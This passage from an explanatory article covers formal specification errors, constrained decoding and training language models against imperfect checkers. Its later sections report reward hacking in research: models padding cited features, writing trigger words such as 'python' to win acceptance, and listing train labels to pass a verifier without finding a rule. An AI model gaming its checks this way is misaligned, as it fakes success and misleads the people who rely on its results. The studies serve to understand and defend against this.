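If the engineer uses the wrong formula as a test, it rejects every factory that has a tank, and somebody would soon notice. The formula is more dangerous as a premise. A solver infers from "everything is a pump" that T1 is a pump. If the ontology also contains the rule that nothing is both a pump and a tank, the premises contradict each other. Every statement follows from contradictory premises, so the solver could prove that P2 supplies T1 and also that it doesn't.

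*Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts such mistakes by whether software can detect them. A theorem prover can detect a missing bracket, or a relation that has two arguments in one formula and one in another. It can't detect a wrong quantifier, operator or predicate, because the formula is still well-formed.

Their results show how common these silent errors can be in small models. They trained four models with three to four billion parameters to translate puzzles into logic for a prover to solve. On FOLIO, a set of puzzles with human-annotated logic, the best version of Phi-4-mini wrote formulas that the prover could run for 62% of the puzzles, but only 39% of all the puzzles were answered correctly. More than a third of the translations that ran led to a wrong answer. On ProofWriter, which supplied most of the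 training data, every translation ran and 98% of the answers were right.

### An audit found errors in half of a benchmark

Experts also write faulty specifications. CLEVER, published in 2025, is a test of whether AI can write programs and prove them correct. It contains 161 tasks adapted from HumanEval, each with a description in English and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. A system has to do four things:

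1. Write its own formal specification from the English description.
2. Prove that this specification is equivalent to the reference.
3. Write a program.
4. Prove that the program meets the reference.

In the original test, the best systems completed all four steps on only one task. Sosso and colleagues ran three newer agents: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. If an agent couldn't prove two specifications equivalent, it had to say whether it had failed to find a proof, the specifications reflected different but defensible readings, or one of them was wrong. For either of the last two reasons, it had to supply an argument or a counterexample.

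The researchers merged the verdicts from Claude's three runs and inspected them:

| Verdict | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference specification is arguably wrong | 80 |
| A helper definition is wrong | 1 |
| The reference is sound, and Claude matched it | 65 |
| The reference is sound, but Claude read the description differently | 13 |
| Claude failed | 2 |

They sent every finding to CLEVER's authors, who accepted all of them and are correcting the benchmark. At least one of the other two agents, GPT-5.4 and Kimi, flagged the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 faulty tasks, though their verdicts didn't count toward the table. GPT-5.4 also wrongly flagged eight sound references, and Kimi wrongly flagged one of those eight.

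Some of the faults would let a useless program pass, and others would make a correct program fail:

| Task | Fault in the reference | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a message by shifting its letters | The shift goes the wrong way | A program has to decrypt to pass |
| Answer YES or NO to whether two lists can swap items to make the first all even | The condition works in only one direction | A program that always answers YES passes |
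| Encode a message by swapping upper and lower case and changing vowels | Parentheses are missing | A program that returns the message unchanged passes |
| Build a pile of stones with $n$ levels | The rule also applies to negative $n$ | No program passes |

In 48 of the 80 references, the author had encoded the idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common error, with 15 cases, was writing "and" instead of "if … then", as in the pump example. Another 12 had missing parentheses. Most of the other faulty references misstated the task itself, as in the encryption example.

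Proving programs correct revealed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. Claude proved that 104 of its programs met their reference specifications, but 34 of those specifications were faulty. The 34 proofs are valid, but they don't establish that the programs do what the task descriptions ask, though some may. This method was worst at revealing faults that made a specification too weak. Claude proved a program correct in 13 of the 17 tasks with such faults, compared with 21 of the 64 tasks with other faults.

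A sound reference can also be a problem if the description has more than one reasonable meaning. In one task, the program must return a root of a polynomial as a fraction. Claude's specifications required an exact root, but $x^3 + 2$ has no root that is a fraction. The reference required an approximate root, which was not in the description. Claude wrote a defensible specification for 159 of the 161 tasks but could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference.

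### How two impossible specifications can match

CLEVER's test of equivalence has a flaw of its own. Let $P(f, x)$ mean that program $f$ behaves correctly on input $x$ under one specification, and $Q(f, x)$ the same under the other. CLEVER asks for a proof that

$$\forall f\; \big[\, (\forall x\; P(f,x)) \leftrightarrow (\forall x\; Q(f,x)) \,\big]$$

In words, any program that meets one specification on every input also meets the other on every input. Suppose $P$ requires $f$ to return the largest number in a list, and $Q$ requires the smallest. Neither specification makes an exception for the empty list, which has no numbers to return, so no program meets either one on every input. Both sides of the arrow are therefore false for every program, and Lean accepts a proof that $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent.

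Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences during the audit. In five other runs, an agent proved its specification equivalent to a faulty one because both contained the same mistake or relied on the same faulty helper.

Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications one input at a time:

$$\forall f\; \forall x\; \big[\, P(f,x) \leftrightarrow Q(f,x) \,\big]$$

A program that returns 2 for the list 1, 2 satisfies $P$ there and breaks $Q$, so this version exposes the difference.

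### Catching a wrong specification

The simplest defense is to show people the formal statement before anything depends on it. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for exploring legal and other arguments. Users add rules in plain English, and a language model translates each one into a formal rule. The tool displays the result in formal notation and as a sentence, and the rule takes effect only if the user approves it.

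Fixed templates, not the model, produce that sentence from the formula. The pump mistake would therefore appear as something like "everything is a pump and has been inspected", which an engineer would probably notice. If the model wrote the sentence, it might repeat the user's wording and hide the mistake. But the templates rely on a glossary, and the model writes the entries for new terms. A second call to a model checks for descriptions that don't match their formulas, but it can only warn the user. Bowers and colleagues don't report how often users catch a wrong rule.

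Testing a specification takes less expertise than reading it. An engineer can run it on examples with known answers, including wrong answers that it should reject. A program that always returns YES would have exposed the one-way condition in CLEVER. Automated tests with generated inputs have a mixed record, however. Sosso and colleagues cite one earlier project that used them to find faults in 18 of CLEVER's specifications and another that found counterexamples for 10 tasks. Their own audit found far more, with 80 faulty references.

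Ganguly and colleagues test specifications by proof. A model writes formal claims about a program, some meant to be true and others false. EasyProver then tries to prove each claim or its opposite. If it refutes a claim meant to be true, either the program or the specification is wrong. In a sample of 2,000 claims, it proved 1,054, each within 30 minutes. A claim it can neither prove nor refute gives no information.

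These proofs concern a Lean translation of a program that a model wrote in Rust. The researchers compared the two versions on test inputs and kept 2,045 of 2,356 programs, so only tests support the link between the proof and the program that runs.

A developer can rule out impossible specifications by requiring a *witness*, an example that provably satisfies the specification. For a program specification, the witness is a working program. For the premises of an argument, it is a situation in which they are all true. The factory with an uninspected tank is a witness for the right pump formula combined with the ontology, but no situation that includes a tank could be a witness for the wrong formula combined with the ontology. A witness doesn't show that a specification is strict enough, since the program that always answers YES is a witness too.

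### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, combine several of these defenses to test a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. A language model first translates a document, such as a leave policy, into typed variables and logical rules, which people can read, edit and test. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into the same variables, and a solver checks that translation against the rules.

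Suppose the policy is that full-time employees with at least a year of service can take parental leave. The main verdicts work like this:

| Exchange | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "I'm full-time and have been here three years." "You can take leave." | Valid: the answer follows from the rules |
| The same question. "You can't take leave." | Invalid: the answer contradicts the rules |
| "I'm full-time." "You can take leave." | Satisfiable: the answer could be true, but it depends on the length of service |
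| "I've been here three years, and I started last month." "You can take leave." | Impossible: the facts contradict each other |

The "impossible" verdict guards against the problem in the pump example, where contradictory premises would prove any conclusion. The service also returns a verdict of ambiguous translation when several translations of the same exchange disagree.

Amazon advertised an accuracy of up to 99%. The solver is deterministic, but language models translate both the policy and the conversation, so the service can't offer the guarantee of a proof kernel. Agreement between translations doesn't help if the stored rule is wrong. Suppose the policy offers leave "to full-time employees and to employees with a year of service", meaning either condition is enough. If the model translates this as a rule requiring both conditions and nobody corrects it, the chatbot could wrongly refuse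 leave to a new full-time employee, and the solver would mark the refusal as valid.

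## Which rules belong in the decoder and which in a later check?

Masking suits a rule if software can enforce it exactly on unfinished text and people would learn nothing useful from seeing it broken. Rules about brackets and field names meet both conditions. Rules about which things exist usually fail the second, because masking can turn a mistake a later check would catch into a false record that passes.

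### Sorting the factory's rules

| Rule | Can unfinished text break it? | What enforcing it takes | What a violation might reveal | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets and field names are correct | Yes | The grammar | Nothing | Decoder |
| A name is P or T and a digit | Yes | The grammar | Little | Decoder |
| A supplier is a pump | Yes | The ontology | The model misread the notes | Later check |
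| Every name is in the inventory | Yes | The current inventory | A new pump | Later check |
| Every tank has a supplier | No | All the records | A missing record | Later check |

Unfinished text can't break the last rule, because the model could still add the missing record. Electronic circuits have similar rules, such as needing a connection to ground, which the model could add at any point before it stops writing. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) describes such rules as properties of a graph, which masking against an ordinary schema doesn't guarantee. Only three of GPT-4o-mini's circuits, or 2.0%, broke the schema itself. One was an answer in Spanish prose, and another used a relay, which the schema didn't allow. A mask would have forced the model to replace the relay with a permitted component, which may not have been what the user wanted.

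A decoder can restrict a field to one of three names, but some rules need a later check because they cover data that the model can't see while it writes. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Document-to-Database* that a model extracts facts from one passage at a time, while a database's rules about identifiers and links apply across all its tables. Their system therefore extracts records, checks the whole database, and returns to the documents when it finds a conflict. Tests that run a program also have to wait until the model has finished writing it.

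Some violations are hardly worth leaving to a later check, because the decoder can prevent them. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, between 7% and 21% of the small models' outputs broke the schema. The models left out a field or wrote the text "4.98" where the schema required the number 4.98, and the same faults recurred at different randomness settings. Masking tokens that would break the schema made every output valid.

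A mask also has to allow every correct answer, and even a simple grammar can fail to do that. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Li, Zhang and Lv in which a JSON schema stopped open models from calling tools. The models begin a tool call with an angle bracket, which the grammar didn't allow anywhere. A later check with this kind of mistake rejects good outputs, but people can see what it rejected.

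### What masking and rejection cost

Suppose a record is 200 tokens long and each token has a 0.5% chance of breaking a rule, whatever the other tokens are. The share of drafts that pass is

$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$$

so a system that discards bad drafts needs 2.7 drafts on average, or about 545 tokens. If the checker follows along and stops each draft at its first violation, the average falls to about 345 tokens. Masking needs one draft of 200 tokens.

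| Chance of a violation per token | Tokens in the record | Drafts that pass | Average drafts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 200 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 2.3% | 200 | 1% | About 100 |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 0.004% | About 22,600 |

Real mistakes are less independent than this. A model that always writes prices as text will fail the check on every draft, so resampling won't help, though an error message might.

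Masking slows generation a little. If it reduces speed by a fraction $r$, it takes less time than resampling whenever more than that fraction of drafts would fail. In the tests on small models, XGrammar usually reduced speed by 1.6% to 3.7%, well below the models' failure rates of 7% to 21%. Outlines reduced speed by 9% to 13% for four of the five models and took an average of two to five seconds to prepare each schema.

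Richer rules can be faster to check after generation than to enforce in the decoder. The type constraint that Mündler and colleagues built for TypeScript added 39% to 52% to the time per program. It therefore saves time over discarding failed programs and trying again only if more than 28% to 34% of programs would otherwise fail to compile. The strongest models they tested failed far less often, so running an ordinary compiler afterwards is faster for those models. This comparison counts only valid outputs, but rejection also preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to them, which masking tokens during decoding can distort.

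### Measuring how often a model breaks a rule

The choice between masking and rejection depends partly on the failure rate, which developers usually estimate by sampling. If 300 independent drafts contain no violation, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Estimating much lower rates takes more drafts or a better way to choose the inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* describes a method that learns which inputs cause most failures and samples those inputs more often. On templates for school mathematics problems, the method needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling.

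Sampling can miss violations that are individually unlikely but common when added together. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, instead calculate guaranteed limits on how often a model obeys a rule for a given prompt. Their program, BEAVER, builds a tree of possible outputs, with the model's probabilities on its branches. It repeatedly takes the most probable branch that it hasn't resolved. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the possible next tokens. If the text is complete, a checker tests it. At any moment,

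$$P_{\text{lower}} = \text{total probability of outputs that passed}$$

$$P_{\text{upper}} = 1 - \text{total probability of outputs that failed}$$

The true rate lies between the two, because everything unresolved could still go either way.

The earlier date example, in which the model usually writes `12` and then a forbidden slash, shows how quickly constraints can narrow the model's options. In the table, the rest of each date counts as a single step.

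| What BEAVER examines | What it finds | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Two possible beginnings, `12` and `2026` | 0% | 100% |
| The text after `12` | A slash, with total probability 0.891 | 0% | 10.9% |
| The text after `2026` | A valid date, with total probability 0.1 | 10% | 10.9% |

BEAVER can count the slash as a failure immediately because no later text can fix it. From these limits, an engineer can tell that resampling would take nine or ten drafts per date and that the prompt or the decoder needs fixing.

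Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts per task, all designed to provoke bad behavior. They called a prompt risky if fewer than 90% of the model's possible responses obeyed the rule. For a rule against toxic text, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that sampled whole responses, using less than a quarter as many model runs. For insecure code, it identified only 1.2 times as many and left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model.

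BEAVER needs the model's probabilities and took about two minutes per prompt in tests with responses of at most 32 tokens. The computation can grow quickly with response length. BEAVER measures only how often the model obeys the rule, so a low rate shows that a developer has to do something, but not whether a mask would lead to the right answer.

### When a mask turns an error into a falsehood

In the earlier example of the unregistered pump P9, after writing `P`, the model gives `9` a probability of 0.90, `1` 0.06 and `2` 0.04 (the numbers are invented). If the grammar allows any digit, the model usually writes P9, and the inventory check rejects it. If the grammar allows only registered pumps, the model writes P1 60% of the time and P2 40% of the time, and all of these false records pass the inventory check.

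However, a mask can help more when it also rules out impossible answers, as in the last-letter test by Nguyen and colleagues. An inventory mask helps if the notes say P1 and the model might otherwise write P7, but it can't help with P9, because the mask excludes the right answer.

Whether to enforce the pump inventory in the decoder or in a later check depends on how often the model misnames a pump and how often the inventory lacks a real one. Suppose an unmasked model names an unregistered pump in 50 of 1,000 records. In 30 of these the model made a mistake, and in the other 20 the pump is real but new. A later check rejects all 50, and someone has to review them. A mask that allows only registered names might correct many of the 30 mistakes, but it would make the other 20 records false and leave no list of the records it changed.

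*The Constraint Tax* measures this effect most directly. Its main experiment compared asking for JSON with enforcing a schema, using simple problems and three models with fewer than two billion parameters.

| Result | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record, right answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid record, wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid record | 38.5% | 0% |

Enforcing the schema cut the share of outputs that a parser would reject from 38.5% to zero, but it didn't add any usable right answers overall. These totals don't track individual records, and the schema had room only for an answer, so some of the new errors may come from the lack of space for reasoning. On logic problems, the share of usable right answers did rise, from 27.2% to 33.3%, because the models had often put the right value in a malformed record.

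In a second experiment, one of these models filled in calendar requests. Every record was valid with or without enforcement, but accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Masking invalid records can't explain the drop, because the model produced none without enforcement. A mask has no effect on text it allows, so either the grammar blocked something that the validator accepted, such as a different spacing or order of fields, or the two runs differed in some other way.

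The missing pump has a closer parallel in code generation. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) built a grammar from the documentation of Python libraries, so that a model could call only documented functions with documented parameters. When a model had to draw a horizontal plot, the grammar made it use real parameters instead of the one it had invented without the grammar, but the plot was still wrong.

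They also let the model finish, then asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to repair the programs that failed. The table shows the share of correct programs for Qwen3-8B on three sets of problems.

| Problems | No help | Grammar during generation | Repair with a type checker's report | Repair without the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 34.2% | 29.9% | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| ODEX | 33.2% | 28.3% | 35.8% | 39.5% |
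| BigCodeBench | 40.9% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 44.9% |

The comparison favors repair, which had help from a stronger model and began with programs already known to fail. It also shows that a checker's feedback doesn't always help, since o3-mini did better here without the report. The grammar lowered accuracy in six of the nine combinations of model and problem set. Miranda-Pena and colleagues attribute some of this loss to gaps in the documentation, which made valid code impossible to write. The grammar also let some invented features through, because it recognized a call only if the program used the library's name.

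None of these experiments used a leading model or tracked what replaced each blocked name. They show that the effect occurs in small models, but not how large it would be in a system like the factory's.

### Three remedies

The obvious remedy is to add "unknown" to the list of allowed answers. Lee tested this with small models that had to choose one of ten tools for a request, or "None" if no tool suited it. The mask always allowed "None". The test used 200 requests, each once with a suitable tool on the list and once without. These are the results in English:

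| Model | Correctly chose "None", free | Correctly chose "None", masked | Right tool, free | Right tool, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |

The mask made the models much better at naming a tool and worse at declining to name one, though in Korean only the middle model declined significantly less often. Some of the difference comes from the mask stopping the answer after one line. For the largest model, stopping there was enough to raise the share of right tools from 12.9% to 66.6%. An "unknown" option is still worth adding, since a model can't decline without it, but it needs testing on cases where "unknown" is the right answer. In the factory, the engineer could also add a field for the name exactly as the notes give it, so that the record keeps "P9".

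Another remedy is to log how much probability the mask removes. In the P9 example, the log would record that the mask blocked `9` and removed 0.90 of the probability. Lee found that the removed probability did not predict lost "None" answers below about 0.48 but predicted them strongly above it. The analysis was exploratory, and the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.32 to 0.52.

A high value can also be harmless. When Lee sent the same requests in a chat format, the models tended to begin by repeating a label from the prompt, and the median probability removed rose to between 0.85 and 1.00. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* likewise notes that masks often remove a lot of probability at quotation marks and field names, even when the model has the right answer. The log is more useful if it covers only places where the model chooses content and records the most likely token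 that the mask blocked.

The third remedy, checking a free draft before any mask applies, is the most direct. The model writes its findings in ordinary text, and software compares anything that looks like a pump's name with the inventory. It finds that P9 isn't in the inventory and stops before a mask can replace it. This works well for codes, but the search would miss a description such as "the new pump by the door". A free draft without this check doesn't solve the problem, because the mask would still replace P9 when the model copied its answer into the record.

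In the calendar experiment from *The Constraint Tax*, the model wrote records without enforcement and ordinary code then repackaged them, which kept accuracy at 91.5%.

### Systems that divide the work

PRISM, the system from Ma and colleagues that constrains structure during generation and checks meaning afterwards, also places rules according to their source. It can compile rules from a machine-readable model of the domain into either masks or later checks. A language model proposes further rules from manuals and regulations, but PRISM uses these only in later checks because they may depend on the whole document. Before admitting such a rule, PRISM links its terms to known entities and tests it for contradictions with the other rules. Using later checks also helps if the language model misreads a manual, because a wrong check produces a rejection that a person can investigate, whereas a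 wrong mask would silently steer every output.

One of PRISM's later checks requires that the transitions between a system's modes never form a loop. Unfinished text can already break this rule, since nothing the model adds afterward can remove a loop. But the automata that PRISM uses for masking can't track every path through an arbitrarily large graph, so it's simpler to test the finished graph.

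When a check fails, PRISM prompts the model for a targeted repair, and the prompt includes the missing reference or the conflicting conditions. PRISM also logs the allowed tokens and the chosen token at every step. The log doesn't include how much probability the mask removed, so it wouldn't show that the model would have written P9 without the mask.

A developer can also take some fields away from the model. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns industrial shift logs into structured summaries. In the first version, a model wrote the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections.

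The developers then checked every field to see whether its value already existed in the log. More than half did, including times, severity levels and record numbers. In the new version, ordinary code copies those fields. The model only sorts records into sections and fills in fields that need judgment, and each of its answers includes the number of the record it concerns. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the software keeps the original and logs the difference.

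This raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts when the operator had logged no system conditions. The developers changed the code to record what it had examined and that it had found nothing, which raised the share to 73% and then 100%. A mask that required at least one entry per section would also have reached 100%, but it would have forced the model to invent an event on a quiet shift. The test used only 15 synthetic logs, and the percentages measure whether sections had content, not whether the model's judgments were right.

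InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, also favors replacing generation with lookups where possible. It compared six layers for making a model's output more reliable. Voting among several answers and asking the model to correct itself withheld doubtful records but didn't recover accuracy. Deterministic checks did better than paid models, and the quality of the first extraction limited how well the whole system could perform.

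InfoQ recommends tracking *yield*, the share of usable records that a system delivers, as well as accuracy. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 records, of which 800 are correct, and a later check withholds 130 wrong records and 20 correct ones. Accuracy among the remaining 850 rises from 80% to 92%, but the number of correct records falls from 800 to 780. A lookup that copies a value from its source can turn a wrong record into a correct one, which raises both accuracy and the number of correct records.

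## What happens when a model is trained against the checker?

A propose-and-check loop leaves the model unchanged, so a fault in the checker matters only when a candidate happens to trigger it. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses the checker's verdicts to update the model, which makes the model more likely to produce whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

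### How verdicts change the model

One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training software compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.

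For the comparison, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, give a widely used formula. If an answer has reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer's *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the factory's engineer trains a model to read maintenance notes, using the type rule and the inventory as the checker. For a note about P1, the model writes four answers.

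| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| P1 supplies T1 | 1 | +1 |
| P2 supplies T1 | 1 | +1 |
| T1 supplies P1 | 0 | −1 |
| P9 supplies T1 | 0 | −1 |

The false second answer has the same advantage as the true one. After enough rounds, the model could earn full reward by writing "P2 supplies T1" whatever the note contains. Once every answer in a group passes, the rewards are all equal, so the model learns nothing more from that prompt.

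### Why training finds rare faults

A checker can seem accurate on ordinary outputs and still fail badly in training. Suppose a model gets easy tasks right 20% of the time and never gets hard tasks right. Before training, one in 1,000 of its answers to each kind of task contains a trick that makes the checker wrongly accept it. The checker makes no other mistakes.

Suppose training eliminates the rejected answers and keeps the relative odds of the accepted ones. About 0.5% of answers to easy tasks will then contain the trick, but all answers to hard tasks will, because nothing else passes. If half the tasks are hard, the trick will appear in about half of all answers.

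Picking the best of $N$ samples applies the same pressure, but more weakly. It can make any particular answer at most $N$ times as likely, so with ten samples the trick would appear at most 1% of the time. Training has no such limit, because each round starts from the model that the last one produced.

Even so, drawing more samples can make the chosen answer worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider a scorer that gives right answers a higher average score but gives wrong ones more varied scores. In a small batch, the top score usually belongs to a right answer. In a large batch, it increasingly belongs to an unusually lucky wrong one. If the scores follow normal distributions, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

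$$n^\star = e^{\,d^2 / (2s^2)}$$

samples, where $d$ is the difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers, and $s$ is the difference between their standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, that is about 3,000 samples. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, it is only about seven.

Adding a second judge often doesn't help, because different judges make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight language model judges.

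Some developers sample answers from a model until one passes the checker, then train the model on that answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that the more attempts a problem needed, the more often the passing answer was wrong.

### An experiment with an exact measure of quality

Developers usually can't tell whether a rising reward reflects better answers, because the checker is their only measure. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which software can compute the true quality of every answer.

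The task uses access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's requests. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the stated intent, which combine into 124,416 possible contexts. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features behind it. Software checks all the contexts to find every *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features that settles the decision whatever the others are, and from which no feature can be removed. For example, if a policy blocks guests from deleting files, the reason for blocking such a request is the role and the tool.

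The true quality of an explanation combines its precision $P$, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, with its recall $R$, the share of the best-matching reason that it covers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The score also drops if the output is too long or states the wrong decision. If three features settle a decision and the model cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it cites eight features, including the three, precision falls to 3/8 and the score falls to 0.55.

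The researchers then built seven degraded checkers. Before any training, they measured each one's *selection error*, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. Choosing at random would score 0.5. They trained a four-billion-parameter model against each checker for 150 steps, while the exact checker scored every output in the background. True quality started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two runs.

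| Checker | Its fault | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Ignores the reasons and rewards the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Rewards any set of features that settles the decision, however padded | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Rewards coverage of the true reasons, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
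| Noisy | Misreads whether the model cited each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse | Can't tell related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | Has a model extract the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The judge's selection error comes from a separate audit on the training policies.

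The runs fell into four patterns. Under the sufficiency and recall-only checkers, the model learned to pad its citations with extra features. In one sufficiency run, the reported reward reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Citing nearly every feature reliably includes enough of them to settle the decision.

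The outcome-only checker stopped providing a useful training signal almost immediately. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so all the rewards in the group were equal in 137 of the 150 steps.

With 5% noise, the model scored 0.821 after training, close to the exact runs, but with 15% or 30% noise it scored lower than it had before training.

The last three checkers did little or no harm because they mostly ranked explanations correctly, even though they got scores wrong. Removing the most influential rule from a policy changes 10.1% of all decisions, but the selection error is only 0.042. The advantage formula depends mainly on how answers in a group compare, so a checker that scores them all too low has nearly the same effect on training as an accurate one.

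Damage, meaning the loss of true quality relative to training with the exact checker, depends on more than selection error. The recall-only and noisy checkers had similar selection errors and did similar damage, even though the model learned nothing from half the steps in the recall-only run. Arunkumar and colleagues found that damage grew with selection error multiplied by the share of steps in which rewards differed. It grew 2.3 times as fast for *optimistic* checkers, which on average score outputs above their true quality. An optimistic checker can reward a bad habit the model can learn, whereas a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good answers.

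### What held up in the repeat runs

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, and found the same four patterns. The sufficiency checker lowered true quality in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven, and optimistic checkers again did more damage for a given selection error.

The size of the damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs with the sufficiency checker but between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats. Differences in numerical precision, number of trainable parameters and amount of training didn't explain the gap. As predicted, a second model that had shown little damage lost 0.087 after better initial training, perhaps because a model must be fairly competent to exploit the fault.

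They also tested the trained models on real public policies. The model that had learned to pad still did so, but it had the highest overall score, 0.779, because citing almost everything raised its recall to 0.965. The overall score alone would therefore not have revealed the problem. All the trained models were small and all the tasks concerned access policies, so the results support using the audit to rank checkers more strongly than using it to predict how much quality a model will lose.

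### Random errors and repeatable ones

Other experiments suggest that a fairly unreliable checker is good enough. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write short programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, with probability $p$, they reversed every result in a group of answers. Final scores stayed within one percentage point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses.

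This works because the noise has no pattern for the model to learn. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

With 20% noise in the checker's verdicts, the training signal is 60% as strong as usual and still favors correct answers. The software generated new errors each time, so no particular wrong answer kept passing.

The noise rates in these two studies aren't comparable. Arunkumar and colleagues applied 15% noise to each of ten features, which corrupts about 80% of explanations.

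Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language model judges, whose errors do have patterns. With a small judge, the trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The comparable figure for clean training was 0.900. This was a single run, but it resembles the result with the sufficiency checker.

Egashira and colleagues directly compared random and repeatable checker errors. They trained two small models on sums with decimals and introduced a different fault into the checker each time.

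| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in English | Rises much more slowly |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
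| Accepts anything that contains "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

Wrongly rejecting answers did less harm than wrongly accepting them, because the models could avoid whatever triggered a rejection. When the checker rejected English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to get past the language detector by repeating words. When the checker accepted rough answers, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50.

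The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote after them. Models that began with "Certainly" went on to do the sum properly, while models that wrote "python" produced imitation code followed by an invented result, so the checker was rewarding a method that gave wrong answers. Although accepting rough answers on only one side of the true value lets fewer wrong answers through at first, it did more harm, probably because it taught the models to give answers that were too high or too low.

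### Models that list answers instead of finding rules

Checkers that nobody has sabotaged can also have repeatable faults. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual checker tests whether the rule labels the given trains correctly. A model can pass without finding any rule by listing the label of each train, starting with "train 0 is eastbound".

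To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and tested the same answer again, which breaks a list of the old names but not a real rule. GPT-5-nano used such lists in 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, and GPT-5-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, used them in 59. GPT-5 used them in four of all 1,000 tasks. The models that the researchers believed were built without RLVR never used them.

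Because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, the comparison can't show that RLVR was the cause. Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one with the usual checker and one with a stricter checker that renamed everything first. With the usual checker, the reward and the score on renamed tasks diverged around step 250, and the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

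### Which repeatable faults grow

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose that a fault grows if the same wrong answer passes on many tasks. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, and they varied how many problems had the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong.

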